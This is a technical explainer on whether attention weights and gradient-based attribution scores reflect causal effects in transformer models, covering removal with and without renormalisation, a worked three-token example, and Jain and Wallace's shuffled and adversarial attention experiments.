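# Attention weights and gradients as attribution scores, and what they show about the causes of a model's output

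## Attention weights, attribution scores and causal effects

Attention is an operation that builds a neural network's representation of one position in a sequence from vectors at other positions. The sequence is usually text, and each position holds one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The network computes a non-negative attention weight for each position it reads from, and these weights sum to 1. Researchers have displayed the weights as explanations of a model's output since the early days of attention, because a word with a large weight seems to have mattered.

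Whether a word or its attention weight mattered is a causal question about whether, and by how much, the output would have changed if the weight had been different or the word absent. One can find out by making the change and running the model again. This is slow when there are thousands of changes to test, so much of the field computes attribution scores instead. These numbers represent how much each part of the input or the model contributed to a given output. Some attribution scores are the attention weights themselves, while others are computed from gradients or by multiplying attention weights by gradients.

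### Inside an attention head

An attention head takes one vector $x_i$ per position as input. Three learned matrices turn each vector into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Roughly, the queries and keys determine which positions match, and the values contain the information that the head moves between positions.

When position $i$ reads, the head takes the dot product of $q_i$ with every key $k_j$ and divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of components in a key. The result is the attention logit $s_{ij}$. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each by their total, which gives the attention weights $A_{ij}$. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results:

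$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote the same thing for all positions at once, with queries, keys and values stacked into matrices:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

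A single $A_{ij}$, from one reading position to one source position in one head, is an attention connection.

The softmax makes the attention weights sum to 1, so raising one position's logit raises its weight and lowers all the others. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the weights unchanged. A weight of 0.7 on a word therefore depends on that word's key and on the keys of all the other words that can be attended to.

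The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is there to limit the size of the logits. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues used 64 components, so without the division a typical logit would be around 8 in size. A gap of 8 between two logits makes one weight about 3,000 times the other. When one weight is near 1, small changes in the logits barely change the weights, which is called softmax saturation. The gradient with respect to a position's logit can then be close to zero even when that position supplies almost all of the head's output.

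An attention layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. The usual description is that the layer concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by one more matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and adding the results to the residual stream, a running sum that later layers take as input. Because each head contributes one term to this sum, removing a head is a well-defined operation.

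### One weight per word, or thousands

Attention was first added to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a state vector forward. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) used one recurrent network to read the source sentence forwards and another to read it backwards, and joined their two states at each word. To produce each word of the translation, the model scored each joint state with a small feedforward network, applied a softmax to the scores and took the weighted sum of the states. Text classifiers later adopted this design. Bastings and Filippova (2020) explain in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that a classifier with a single input text has no second sequence to supply a query, so it uses a trained vector or no query at all. Such a classifier has a single attention mechanism,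 close to the output, with one weight per word.

The transformer of Vaswani and colleagues dropped recurrence and stacked self-attention layers, in which the queries, keys and values all come from the previous layer's output for the same sequence. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks*, a 2026 survey, contrasts attention that augments another network with attention as the primary operation, as in the transformer. For anyone hoping to read explanations from attention, the change is mostly in the number of weights. The original encoder had six layers of eight heads, so a sentence of 20 tokens yields 48 grids of 400 attention weights, 19,200 in all. To get a single score for the attention on a word, someone has to choose a layer, average the weights or multiply them across layers.

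In both designs, the vector that a head reads at position $j$ contains information about more than word $j$. Bahdanau and colleagues noted that each state in their model contains information about the whole input, with a strong focus on the nearby words. In a transformer, the earlier attention layers mix information from different positions. A large weight on position $j$ therefore shows that the head took a lot from that position, but not which words the content originally came from.

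### How weights became explanations

Machine translation made attention weights look like good measures of importance. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights as a grid, with source words along one side and translated words along the other, and read the bright cells as the source positions that were "more important" for each output word. A bilingual reader could check the grid and see that where French reverses the order of "European Economic Area", the bright cells reverse too. The weights for each output word also sum to 1, so they were easy to read as shares, and the paper interpreted each weight as the probability that a target word aligns with a source word.

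Three years later Vaswani and colleagues mentioned, as a side benefit, that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and noted that many heads seemed to track the syntax of the sentence. The practice of highlighting the words with the largest weights then spread to tasks where no bilingual reader could check the results. Convenience helped it spread, since a single ordinary run of the model produces a weight for each token. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, calls the notion of importance at that stage abstract and ill-defined. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, add that people rarely stated their assumption that a token receiving strong attention matters for the decision. In 2019 several groups started replacing the weights to see whether the output changed, and a long dispute followed.

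### Gradients and causal effects

Let $f$ be the model's score for one candidate output, such as a class or a next word. The gradient of $f$ with respect to a quantity $a$ inside the model is the rate at which $f$ changes as $a$ changes slightly. One backward pass gives the gradients for every weight and every input, which is their main appeal.

A causal effect is a difference between two runs:

$$\text{effect} = f(\text{original run}) - f(\text{intervened run})$$

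The input and the parameters stay the same except for the stated change, and a positive effect means that whatever the experimenter removed had been supporting the output. Observing the counterfactual takes only one more forward pass, whereas in medicine nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Unless the model includes deliberate randomness, there is no noise to average out.

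A gradient gives a first-order approximation of an effect. It treats the model as linear around its current state, so changing $a$ by $\delta$ should change $f$ by about $\delta \cdot \partial f/\partial a$. Setting $a$ to zero means $\delta = -a$, which is why researchers often multiply an attention weight by its gradient. Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity, which is how much the output would respond to a change in an input, from saliency, which is how much the input's actual value contributed to the output. The gradient alone measures sensitivity, and multiplying it by the input is an attempt to measure saliency.

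Gradients can fail to approximate the effect of removal. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, observe that gradients measure sensitivity to infinitesimal changes, while people usually care about removal, which is a finite and often large change. The approximation works if the model is close to linear over the whole distance. Ordinary training does not encourage this linearity, and someone given a finished model may have no easy way to check for it.

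### Which change?

"The causal effect of attention" sounds like one quantity. The literature uses the phrase, or something close to it, for at least these:

1. Deleting an input token. Even this has versions. One can leave the word out, which shortens the text, or keep the position and replace the word's vector with zeros or with a mask token. Everything computed from that word changes, in every layer.
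2. Removing an attention weight without renormalising. The experimenter sets $A_{ij}$ to zero and leaves the other weights as they were. The head's output loses exactly $A_{ij}v_j$.
3. Removing an attention weight with renormalising. The remaining weights grow by a factor of $1/(1-A_{ij})$ so that they sum to 1 again. If the removed weight was 0.9, the others grow tenfold. Setting the attention logit to $-\infty$ does precisely this, and transformers do it routinely to stop a position from reading later ones.
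4. Substituting a whole attention distribution. Chaszczewicz describes shuffled weights, and adversarial ones that someone has searched for to be as far as possible from the originals while the output stays about the same.
5. Patching from another input. The experimenter runs the model on a second text, records an internal quantity such as a key or a head's output, and inserts it into the run on the first.
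6. Removing an attention head, with all its connections at once. Kadem and Zheng describe two ways, setting the head's output to zero or replacing it with its average over a dataset.

These answer different questions, and there is no reason to expect the same number from them. Take the two ways of removing a single weight. Without renormalising, the head's output changes by $-A_{ij}v_j$. With renormalising, a little algebra gives

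$$\frac{A_{ij}}{1-A_{ij}}\,(r_i - v_j)$$

where $r_i$ is the head's original output. Suppose every position holds the same value vector. Then $r_i = v_j$, and removal with renormalising does *nothing at all*, however large the weight was. Removal without renormalising takes away the full share. Neither answer is wrong. One tells you whether the head could have got the same content elsewhere, the other how much of its content came from there.

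Replacing the whole attention distribution measures a single position's effect even less directly. If a very different set of weights leaves the output unchanged, the original set was not necessary, but any particular position may still have contributed. Redundancy also makes the effects of whole heads hard to measure. Kadem and Zheng note that if two heads do the same job, removing either one has a small effect, but removing both has a large one.

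Bastings and Filippova also relay a more radical objection from Grimsley and colleagues (2020), who argue that a causal explanation requires a surgical intervention, and that nobody can intervene on attention in a deep network while holding all the other variables fixed. The objection seems too strong if those variables include ones further downstream, since an intervention that changed nothing downstream would have no effect to measure. It has some force for a single attention weight, because the weights must sum to 1, and changing one means either changing others or breaking that constraint.

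### Two routes through a head

There is a second ambiguity, and it concerns the path an effect takes. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separable from what it moves once it reads. Queries and keys govern the former, values and the output matrix the latter. So a change to the vector at position $j$ can reach the head's output in two ways. It changes the value vector, and it changes the key, which shifts the weights. For small changes the two simply add:

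$$dr_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, dv_j + \sum_j v_j\, dA_{ij}$$

The first sum is the effect through the values with the weights held fixed, and the second is the effect through the weights. An attention weight alone gives no information about $v_j$, so a head can put most of its weight on a position whose value vector is close to zero, and that position then adds almost nothing to the head's output.

Freezing the attention weights isolates the value route. A researcher runs the model once, records every attention weight, then runs it again with those weights fixed while changing something else. In the simplified, attention-only transformers that Elhage and colleagues studied, freezing makes the output a linear function of the input tokens, so the tokens' contributions sum to the output.

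The drawback of freezing the attention weights is that the resulting account can't explain the weights themselves. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, completes it with "Sally". An account with frozen weights traces this output back to the earlier word "Sally", which is correct but nearly useless, because it doesn't explain why the attention heads read from that word rather than another. That depends on the queries and keys. Kamath and colleagues say this missing part was the crux of the computation for many prompts.

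Deleting a token affects the output through both the attention weights and the values. Editing a weight by hand measures the effect of that weight with the values held fixed, but not the effect of whatever made the weight large.

### Faithful to what?

Researchers call an attribution score faithful when it reflects what the model actually does, as opposed to plausible, which means that it looks right to a person. As a definition that is too loose to test. Madsen and colleagues, a team at the company Guide Labs, offer a tighter one. An attribution method is faithful with respect to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$ if it meets two conditions. Agreement requires the scores to predict the observed effects of those interventions to within $\xi$:

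$$|\Delta f - \widehat{\Delta f}| \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta f$ is the change the experimenter measures, and $\widehat{\Delta f}$ is the change predicted from the scores without running the model under the intervention. Validity requires that the model was trained on states altered by the interventions or that its training explicitly regularised for them.

Whether attention is faithful depends on the family of interventions used to test it. The same score can predict the effects of removal very well without renormalising and badly with it. Agreement requires a score to match the size of effects, so a score that ranks ten words in the right order can still get every size wrong. Validity is stricter still, and it suits Guide Labs, which proposed it. Guide Labs trained its own model, Steerling-8B, on masked text, so replacing a token with the mask is valid by design. Few models in the attention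 literature come with any such assurance. It seems sensible to measure agreement and use validity to judge how much to trust the measurement.

An intervention's validity is in doubt if it puts a model into a state that never occurred in training, because the output may then reflect how unusual that state is. Bastings and Filippova point out that when words are deleted, the predicted probability may drop because the damaged text is unlike anything in the training data, and not because an important word is missing. Editing attention weights raises the same problem. Removing some weights without renormalising the rest leaves a sum below 1, which no softmax can produce, and if renormalising increases the remaining weights tenfold, the layers above may receive inputs that are just as unusual.

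*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, a 2025 paper, argues that many kinds of intervention commonly push a model away from its natural states. How much harm this does depends on the direction of the departure. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), which takes the distinction from Grant and colleagues, calls a departure harmless if it lies in directions that the later computation ignores, and "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, so that the expected behaviour appears through a mechanism the model never normally uses. Pernicious departures are the more serious problem because they make the experiment look like a success.

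A partial check is to compare the altered state with the range of states that ordinary inputs produce. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) tests whether an intervention changes the direction and length of an internal vector by more than they already vary between inputs. Passing this test rules out gross disruption, but not a small change in a direction that still disrupts the model. Training on the altered states, as Guide Labs did with masked tokens, is a stronger remedy, but training on masked tokens does not prepare a model for having one attention weight set to zero in a middle layer.

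## A three-token example of weight times gradient

Multiplying an attention weight by its gradient gives a prediction about one intervention in particular, the removal of that weight without renormalising. To see why, treat the model's score $f$ as a function of the attention weights in one head, and leave everything that the head reads unchanged. If an experimenter changes each weight $A_{ij}$ by a small amount $\Delta A_{ij}$, then to first order

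$$f(A + \Delta A) \approx f(A) + \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{ij}}\,\Delta A_{ij}$$

Removing one connection without renormalising means $\Delta A_{ij} = -A_{ij}$ for that connection and zero for all the others. Only one term of the sum survives, so the predicted drop in the output is

$$f(A) - f(A + \Delta A) \approx A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

This is the weight-times-gradient score. The partial derivative is the rate at which $f$ changes when $A_{ij}$ changes and the head's other weights stay fixed. Standard software returns this derivative when someone requests the gradient at the attention weights. Anyone who uses the score has therefore chosen, often without meaning to, to estimate the effect of removing a weight without renormalising the others.

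### What the gradient adds to the weight

Let $u_i$ be the gradient of $f$ with respect to the head's output $r_i$ at the reading position. Since $r_i$ is a weighted sum of value vectors, raising $A_{ij}$ by a tiny $\varepsilon$ moves $r_i$ by $\varepsilon v_j$ and so moves $f$ by $\varepsilon\, u_i \cdot v_j$. It follows that

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{ij}} = u_i \cdot v_j, \qquad A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{ij}} = u_i \cdot (A_{ij} v_j)$$

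*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives the same identity for the training loss. The signs have the opposite meaning there, because a positive gradient of the loss means that more attention to the position would make the prediction worse.

The vector $A_{ij}v_j$ is what position $j$ contributes to the head's output, and the dot product measures how far that vector points in the direction that raises $f$. A large attention weight now gets a score near zero if the value vector is near zero, or if it is long but at right angles to $u_i$ and so makes no difference to $f$. The score is negative if the vector lowers $f$.

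Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a word counted for or against a prediction. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, illustrate this with a sentiment classifier. All the methods they compared marked the word "questionable" as highly significant, but only two showed that it counted against a positive prediction. One multiplied each word's input vector by its gradient, and the other, LIME, fitted a linear model to the outputs on randomly altered copies of the text. Attention weights ranked "popular" first, whether averaged or maximised over heads, and no other method did.

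### Scores from the length of the vector

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed a score that takes less compute, the length of the weighted value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix $W_O$, or $\lVert A_{ij} v_j W_O \rVert$. This score ignores the vector's direction, and it needs no gradient and no choice of output to explain.

They applied it to BERT, a transformer encoder that Google released in 2018, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Clark and colleagues had earlier found that BERT's heads put large weights on the separator token, which marks the end of each passage, and that changing those weights did not affect the model's predictions. The lengths of the transformed vectors explain why. Across heads, the weight on the separator and the length of its transformed vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so large weights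 tended to fall on short vectors and the separator added little to the head's output. For ordinary tokens the correlation was −0.06.

Similarly, rarer words tended to have longer transformed vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while attention weight had almost no relation to word frequency (0.06). BERT reduced the contribution of common words through their value vectors, which a map of attention weights could not show.

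The weight-times-gradient score is a dot product, so it cannot exceed the length of the weighted vector times the length of the gradient. A short weighted vector therefore has a small score unless the gradient is unusually large. A long one can also have a small score, because it may point in a direction that doesn't affect the output. The weighted vector's length is also the same for every output, so it cannot explain why a classifier scored one class above another.

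Later work extended such scores beyond the head. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) measures contributions to the output of the whole attention block, including the residual connection and layer normalisation, a step that rescales each vector. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) sets one token's value vector to zero in every head of a layer, leaves the attention weights unchanged, and measures how far the layer's output moves after the feed-forward network. This carries out removal without renormalising instead of approximating it. The result is still a distance with no sign, and it measures the effect on the layer's output rather than on the model's answer.

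### The example

The following numbers are made up for illustration. One head reads from three tokens with weights $a = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$. Write $g_j$ for the gradient at weight $j$, which by the identity above is the value vector's projection $u \cdot v_j$, and let $g = (1, 3, -2)$. The output is the weighted sum

$$y = \sum_j a_j g_j = 0.6 + 0.9 - 0.2 = 1.3$$

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
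| Attention weight $a_j$ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient $g_j$ | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Weight times gradient | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| Drop in $y$, removal without renormalising | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| Drop in $y$, removal with renormalising | −0.45 | 0.73 | −0.37 |
| Gradient with respect to the attention logit | −0.18 | 0.51 | −0.33 |

The attention weights rank token 1 first, but weight times gradient ranks token 2 first and shows that token 3 lowers the output. The scores are exact here because $y$ is linear in the weights. Setting the weight on token 2 to zero leaves $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$, a drop of 0.9, which matches token 2's score.

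Ranking tokens by the lengths of their weighted value vectors can give a different order. Suppose the gradient $u$ is $(1, 0)$ and the value vectors are $(1, 2.4)$, $(3, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$, which gives the same three projections. The weighted lengths are 1.56, 0.9 and 0.2. Token 1 ranks first because of its second component, which has no effect on $y$, and token 3 seems to raise $y$ slightly when it actually lowers it.

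The three scores also sum to the output, 1.3, so they can look like shares of it. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, show the same property in a toy model with three attention layers, residual connections, fixed attention weights and no nonlinear operations. In each layer, the products of weight and gradient, with the residual connection included, sum to the model's output of 0.0955. They trace the errors of gradient-weighted methods to the assumptions that the model is linear and that it has no bias (a constant added to the output).

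Only linearity matters for estimating causal effects. If a bias of 0.5 raised $y$ to 1.8, the scores would still sum to 1.3, so they would no longer account for the whole output. But every predicted drop would remain exact, because the bias is present in both runs and cancels out.

### Removal with renormalising

Removing token $j$ with renormalising changes the output to $(y - a_j g_j)/(1 - a_j)$, and subtracting this from $y$ gives the drop:

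$$y - \frac{y - a_j g_j}{1 - a_j} = \frac{a_j}{1 - a_j}\,(g_j - y)$$

For token 1 this is $1.5 \times (1 - 1.3) = -0.45$, so removing the most attended token *raises* the output from 1.3 to 1.75. Token 1 contributed 0.6, but removing it shifts its weight to the other tokens. Token 2's weight rises from 0.3 to 0.75, and each unit of weight on token 2 adds three times as much to the output as a unit on token 1.

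The sign of token 1's effect depends on what happens to its attention weight when it is removed. Weight times gradient compares a token's value vector with zero, while removal with renormalising compares it with the attention-weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors.

The formula is also useful outside interpretability. When a language model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, in the KV cache, which becomes the bottleneck for long texts. One remedy is to evict some of the tokens. This is the same as removing them and renormalising, since the softmax then runs over the tokens that are left. Engineers therefore have good reason to want to calculate the effect without trying every token. *PeekKV* (Go and Park, 2026), *DropKV* (2026) and several other papers derive the same closed form for the head's output vector. They subtract the old output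 from the new one, so their expression has the opposite sign from a drop. *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (2026) is unusually explicit that, in this counterfactual, the query, keys and values stay as they were before eviction and only the remaining weights change.

According to *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026), a token is important only if it receives appreciable attention and its value differs from the head's current output. *CAOTE* (2025) gives a small example in which including the values in an attention-based score changes which token is evicted. These methods mostly need to measure how much the output changes, regardless of direction. Go and Park therefore use the length of the change after the output matrix. This is the renormalised counterpart of Kobayashi and colleagues' score, and it also ignores sign.

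*DropKV* also gives the effect of removing a set of tokens $J$ together. Written as a drop in $y$, with $a_J$ for the total weight on the set, it is

$$\frac{1}{1 - a_J}\sum_{j \in J} a_j\,(g_j - y)$$

The effects of removing tokens are therefore not additive when the remaining attention weights are renormalised, even in a linear head. Removing token 1 raises the output by 0.45 and removing token 3 raises it by 0.37, but removing both raises it by 1.7, because token 2 then gets all the attention.

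### The gradient at the attention logit

Someone might hope to capture the competition between tokens by taking the gradient one step earlier, at the attention logit. The derivative of the softmax is

$$\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial s_j} = a_k(\delta_{jk} - a_j)$$

where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by $g_k$ and summing over all the tokens gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_j} = \sum_k g_k\, a_k(\delta_{jk} - a_j) = a_j\,(g_j - y)$$

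In the example this comes to −0.18, 0.51 and −0.33. The three numbers sum to zero because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the attention weights. Agarwal and colleagues and *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) both derive this expression to explain how training changes attention. Both call the comparison with the average an advantage, a term from reinforcement learning.

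The logit gradient is $1 - a_j$ times the drop in output when token $j$ is removed and the remaining weights are renormalised. In a linear head, it always has the same sign as that drop, and it is nearly the same size when the weight is small. For token 1, the drop is 2.5 times as large as the logit gradient. As a weight approaches 1, the logit gradient approaches zero, which is called softmax saturation.

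Multiplying the logit gradient by the logit, by analogy with weight times gradient, does not estimate the effect of removing a token, because removal sends the logit to $-\infty$ and leaves no finite step to multiply by. Adding 10 to every logit also changes all the products without changing the model's behaviour, so the products can't measure anything about that behaviour.

The same expression turns up inside gradients at the input. For a classifier with one attention layer, Lopardo and colleagues derive the gradient with respect to a token's embedding, the vector that enters the layer. With a single head it is

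$$\nabla_{e_j} f = a_j\, W_v^{\top} w + a_j\,(g_j - y)\,\frac{W_k^{\top} q}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $w$ holds the final layer's weights, so that here $g_j = w \cdot v_j$. The term with $W_v$ is the route through the values, and the term with $W_k$ is the route through the keys. An attention weight multiplies both terms, which helps explain why weights and gradients often correlate in shallow models. Lopardo and colleagues caution that this may not hold in deeper ones.

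Competition between tokens also matters when tracing the causes of an attention weight. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces which earlier components make a head attend from one token to another. A component that raises the logit of the attended token has no effect on the weight if it raises all the competitors' logits equally, so the method evaluates the whole row of weights through the softmax. An earlier version of the method used a linear substitute based on the logits, which let spurious components into the results. On a task of completing a sentence with the right person's name, the average trace of Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, shrank from 688 components to 87 between the two versions. Some of that reduction must come from a second change, a more precise way of listing the candidate causes, so the numbers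 don't show how much of it is due to the softmax.

### Adding a sigmoid

Everything up to here has assumed that the output is linear in the attention weights. Suppose instead that the model reports a probability $p = \sigma(5y)$, where the sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At $y = 1.3$ the probability is 0.9985, and the curve is almost flat:

$$\frac{dp}{dy} = 5p(1-p) \approx 0.0075$$

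For token 2, weight times gradient is now $0.9 \times 0.0075 \approx 0.0067$. Removing token 2 without renormalising changes $y$ to 0.4 and lowers the probability by 0.118, to 0.881, so weight times gradient underestimates the drop by a factor of 17.

The scores rank the tokens correctly, because a sigmoid never reverses an order, but they get the proportions wrong. Token 2's score is 1.5 times token 1's, whereas the true drops are 0.118 for token 2 and 0.028 for token 1, a ratio of more than four.

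The score can also overestimate a token's effect. If we shift the sigmoid so that the model starts at $p = 0.5$, where the curve is steepest, the estimated drop in probability for token 2 becomes 1.125. This is more than twice the starting probability, and the true drop is 0.489.

Switching to the logarithm of the probability, a common choice for language models, barely changes the first of these cases, where the estimate is 0.0068 and the true drop is 0.125. Explaining $5y$, the quantity before the sigmoid, does work, because the estimate and the true drop are both 4.5. In a real model this removes only the last nonlinearity, and the layers between the head and the output contain many more. Averaging the gradient over the path from $y = 1.3$ to $y = 0.4$ would also recover the true drop, which is the idea behind integrated gradients.

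### When the score is a causal estimate

Weight times gradient estimates a causal effect if the intervention is specified, the output responds almost linearly over the full range of the change, and the other quantities in the product stay fixed.

Naming the intervention includes naming what takes the removed token's place. LIME replaces words with a token for unknown words, which has a key and a value of its own. For long documents without repeated words, Lopardo and colleagues show that LIME's result for a word is approximately

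$$\tfrac{3}{2}\left(a_j\, w \cdot v_j - a_h\, w \cdot v_h\right)$$

where $h$ marks the unknown-word token in the same position. The expression $a_j\, w \cdot v_j$ is exactly weight times gradient. LIME then subtracts the same product for the replacement, so a word with a large score can still get a LIME value near zero if the replacement would have contributed as much.

How linear real models are has to be measured, and probably varies with the distance from the head to the output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) studies patches to a model's internal state and their first-order effect on the attention logits of heads that read the patched position. In the first block to read that position, the linear description fit well, with median correlations between 0.93 and 0.99 for each model, but it is accurate only while the patch is small compared with the state it alters. The first-order effect also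 predicted poorly where a trained form of patching would act through attention, doing no better than the best of three simple predictors, one of which was the attention weight alone.

In the sigmoid example, the three estimates correlate with the true drops at 0.85, but one of them is wrong by a factor of 17. Even a high correlation therefore cannot establish agreement as Madsen and colleagues use the term, because they require the predicted and measured changes to match in size.

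The head's other weights and its value vectors have to stay fixed. Later layers may change, since an ordinary gradient already includes their response to first order. Problems arise when an intervention changes a weight and its value vector together, as deleting or altering a token generally does. Suppose an edit to the text halves both the weight on token 2, from 0.3 to 0.15, and its projection, from 3 to 1.5. Adding the two first-order effects predicts a drop of 0.9, but the product falls only from 0.9 to 0.225, a drop of 0.675. *DeltaTrace* (2026) makes such attributions exact by multiplying each change by the average of the other quantity before and after the edit, which here assigns 0.3375 of the drop to the weight and 0.3375 to the value. This requires a second run of the model, because the averages use the weights and values from both before and after the edit.

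Some interventions differ in several ways from the one the score estimates. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an image region supports a generated word by setting the attention logits for that region to $-\infty$ in every layer and head and recording the drop in the word's log-probability. Summing the weight-times-gradient scores of all the affected connections gives a first-order estimate of the effect of removing them together without renormalising. The paper's masking renormalises every row it touches, and removing a whole region in one step may be far too large a change for a linear approximation.

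## Replacing attention weights and watching the output

Jain and Wallace (2019) knew of no formal test of whether attention weights explain a model's output, so they ran two in *Attention is not Explanation*. If the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words mattered, and replacing them with very different weights should change the prediction. Neither expectation held consistently for recurrent models.

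Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions, with one state per word and a single attention mechanism before the final layer. They trained it on seven binary classification tasks, including film reviews, news topics and hospital discharge notes. They also trained it on question answering and on natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. For comparison, they trained a much simpler model, the averaging encoder, in which each state depends on only one word.

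### Agreement with gradients and with deletion

For each text, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention weight and compared that ranking with two others, one from gradients and one from leave-one-out, which deletes a word, reruns the model and records how much the prediction changes. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The averages for five of their tasks are below, with a range where the average differs between classes.

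| Task | Weights and gradients, BiLSTM | Weights and gradients, averaging encoder | Weights and leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

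A low correlation doesn't show which ranking is wrong, and the paper does not treat gradients as the truth. The stronger evidence is that gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average. The inference task was an exception. Kendall's $\tau$ also counts the order of the many irrelevant words, which is mostly noise, but that noise should have lowered the correlations between gradients and leave-one-out too.

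Jain and Wallace hold the attention weights fixed when they compute gradients, so the gradients measure how a word affects the output through the values but not through the keys. They argue that this suits a heatmap, whose reader wants to know how much a word mattered given the attention it received. Leave-one-out recomputes the weights and gives similar correlations, so fixing the weights can't be the main reason for the low agreement between the gradients and the attention weights.

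The comparison between the two encoders is less informative than it looks. Written out, the gradient score of word $t$ is

$$g_t = \Big|\sum_s \alpha_s\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial r}\cdot\Big(\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial e_t}\, e_t\Big)\Big|$$

where $e_t$ is the word's embedding, $h_s$ is the state at position $s$, $\alpha_s$ is the attention weight on that state and $r$ is the weighted sum. In the averaging encoder, $h_s$ depends only on word $s$, so every term vanishes except $s = t$. If the encoder has no bias, what remains is $|\alpha_t\, \partial f/\partial \alpha_t|$, which is the weight-times-gradient score without its sign. The correlation of 0.65 is therefore between the attention weight and a product that already contains the attention weight.

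In the BiLSTM, every state contains information about the whole text, so a word's gradient score depends on all the attention weights. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing caused the low correlations. If they were right, the correlations are mainly evidence against treating the weight on position $t$ as a weight on word $t$. Whether the weight on position $t$ affected the output is a separate question, and answering it requires changing the weight.

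### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace kept the BiLSTM's states fixed, randomly shuffled the attention weights across positions and recomputed the prediction. They repeated this 100 times for each text and took the median change in the prediction. For many texts the prediction barely changed, even when one word had originally had a large weight.

They then used an optimiser to search for weights $\tilde\alpha$ as far as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged:

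$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(f(\tilde\alpha), f(\alpha)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical distributions and at most about 0.69, when the two distributions give weight to none of the same positions. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. When the optimiser searched for several alternatives at once, it also pushed them apart.

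The search often found alternative weights that differed from the originals by nearly the maximum possible amount but barely changed the output. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the alternative weights emphasized "was". The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive with either set, and randomly shuffling the original weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006. Such alternatives were only slightly harder to find when one word had a high original weight.

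The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient was diabetic, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the optimiser found only alternative weights similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace think a few words in the notes are near-certain signs of the disease, so the prediction drops when attention moves away from them. The notes of patients without the diagnosis have no such words, and very different weights gave the same prediction.

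The tolerance is also much looser for confident predictions, because it applies to probabilities rather than to the model's score before the sigmoid. Moving a probability from 0.01 to 0.02 requires the score to change by 0.70, while moving it from 0.50 to 0.51 requires a change of only 0.04. If a review has a probability of 0.01, any alternative that makes it look more negative stays within the tolerance, because the probability can't fall by more than 0.01. Some of the striking alternatives may therefore have changed the score considerably.

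### What an unchanged output proves

If different attention weights give the same output, the original weights were not necessary for that output, but they may still have affected it.

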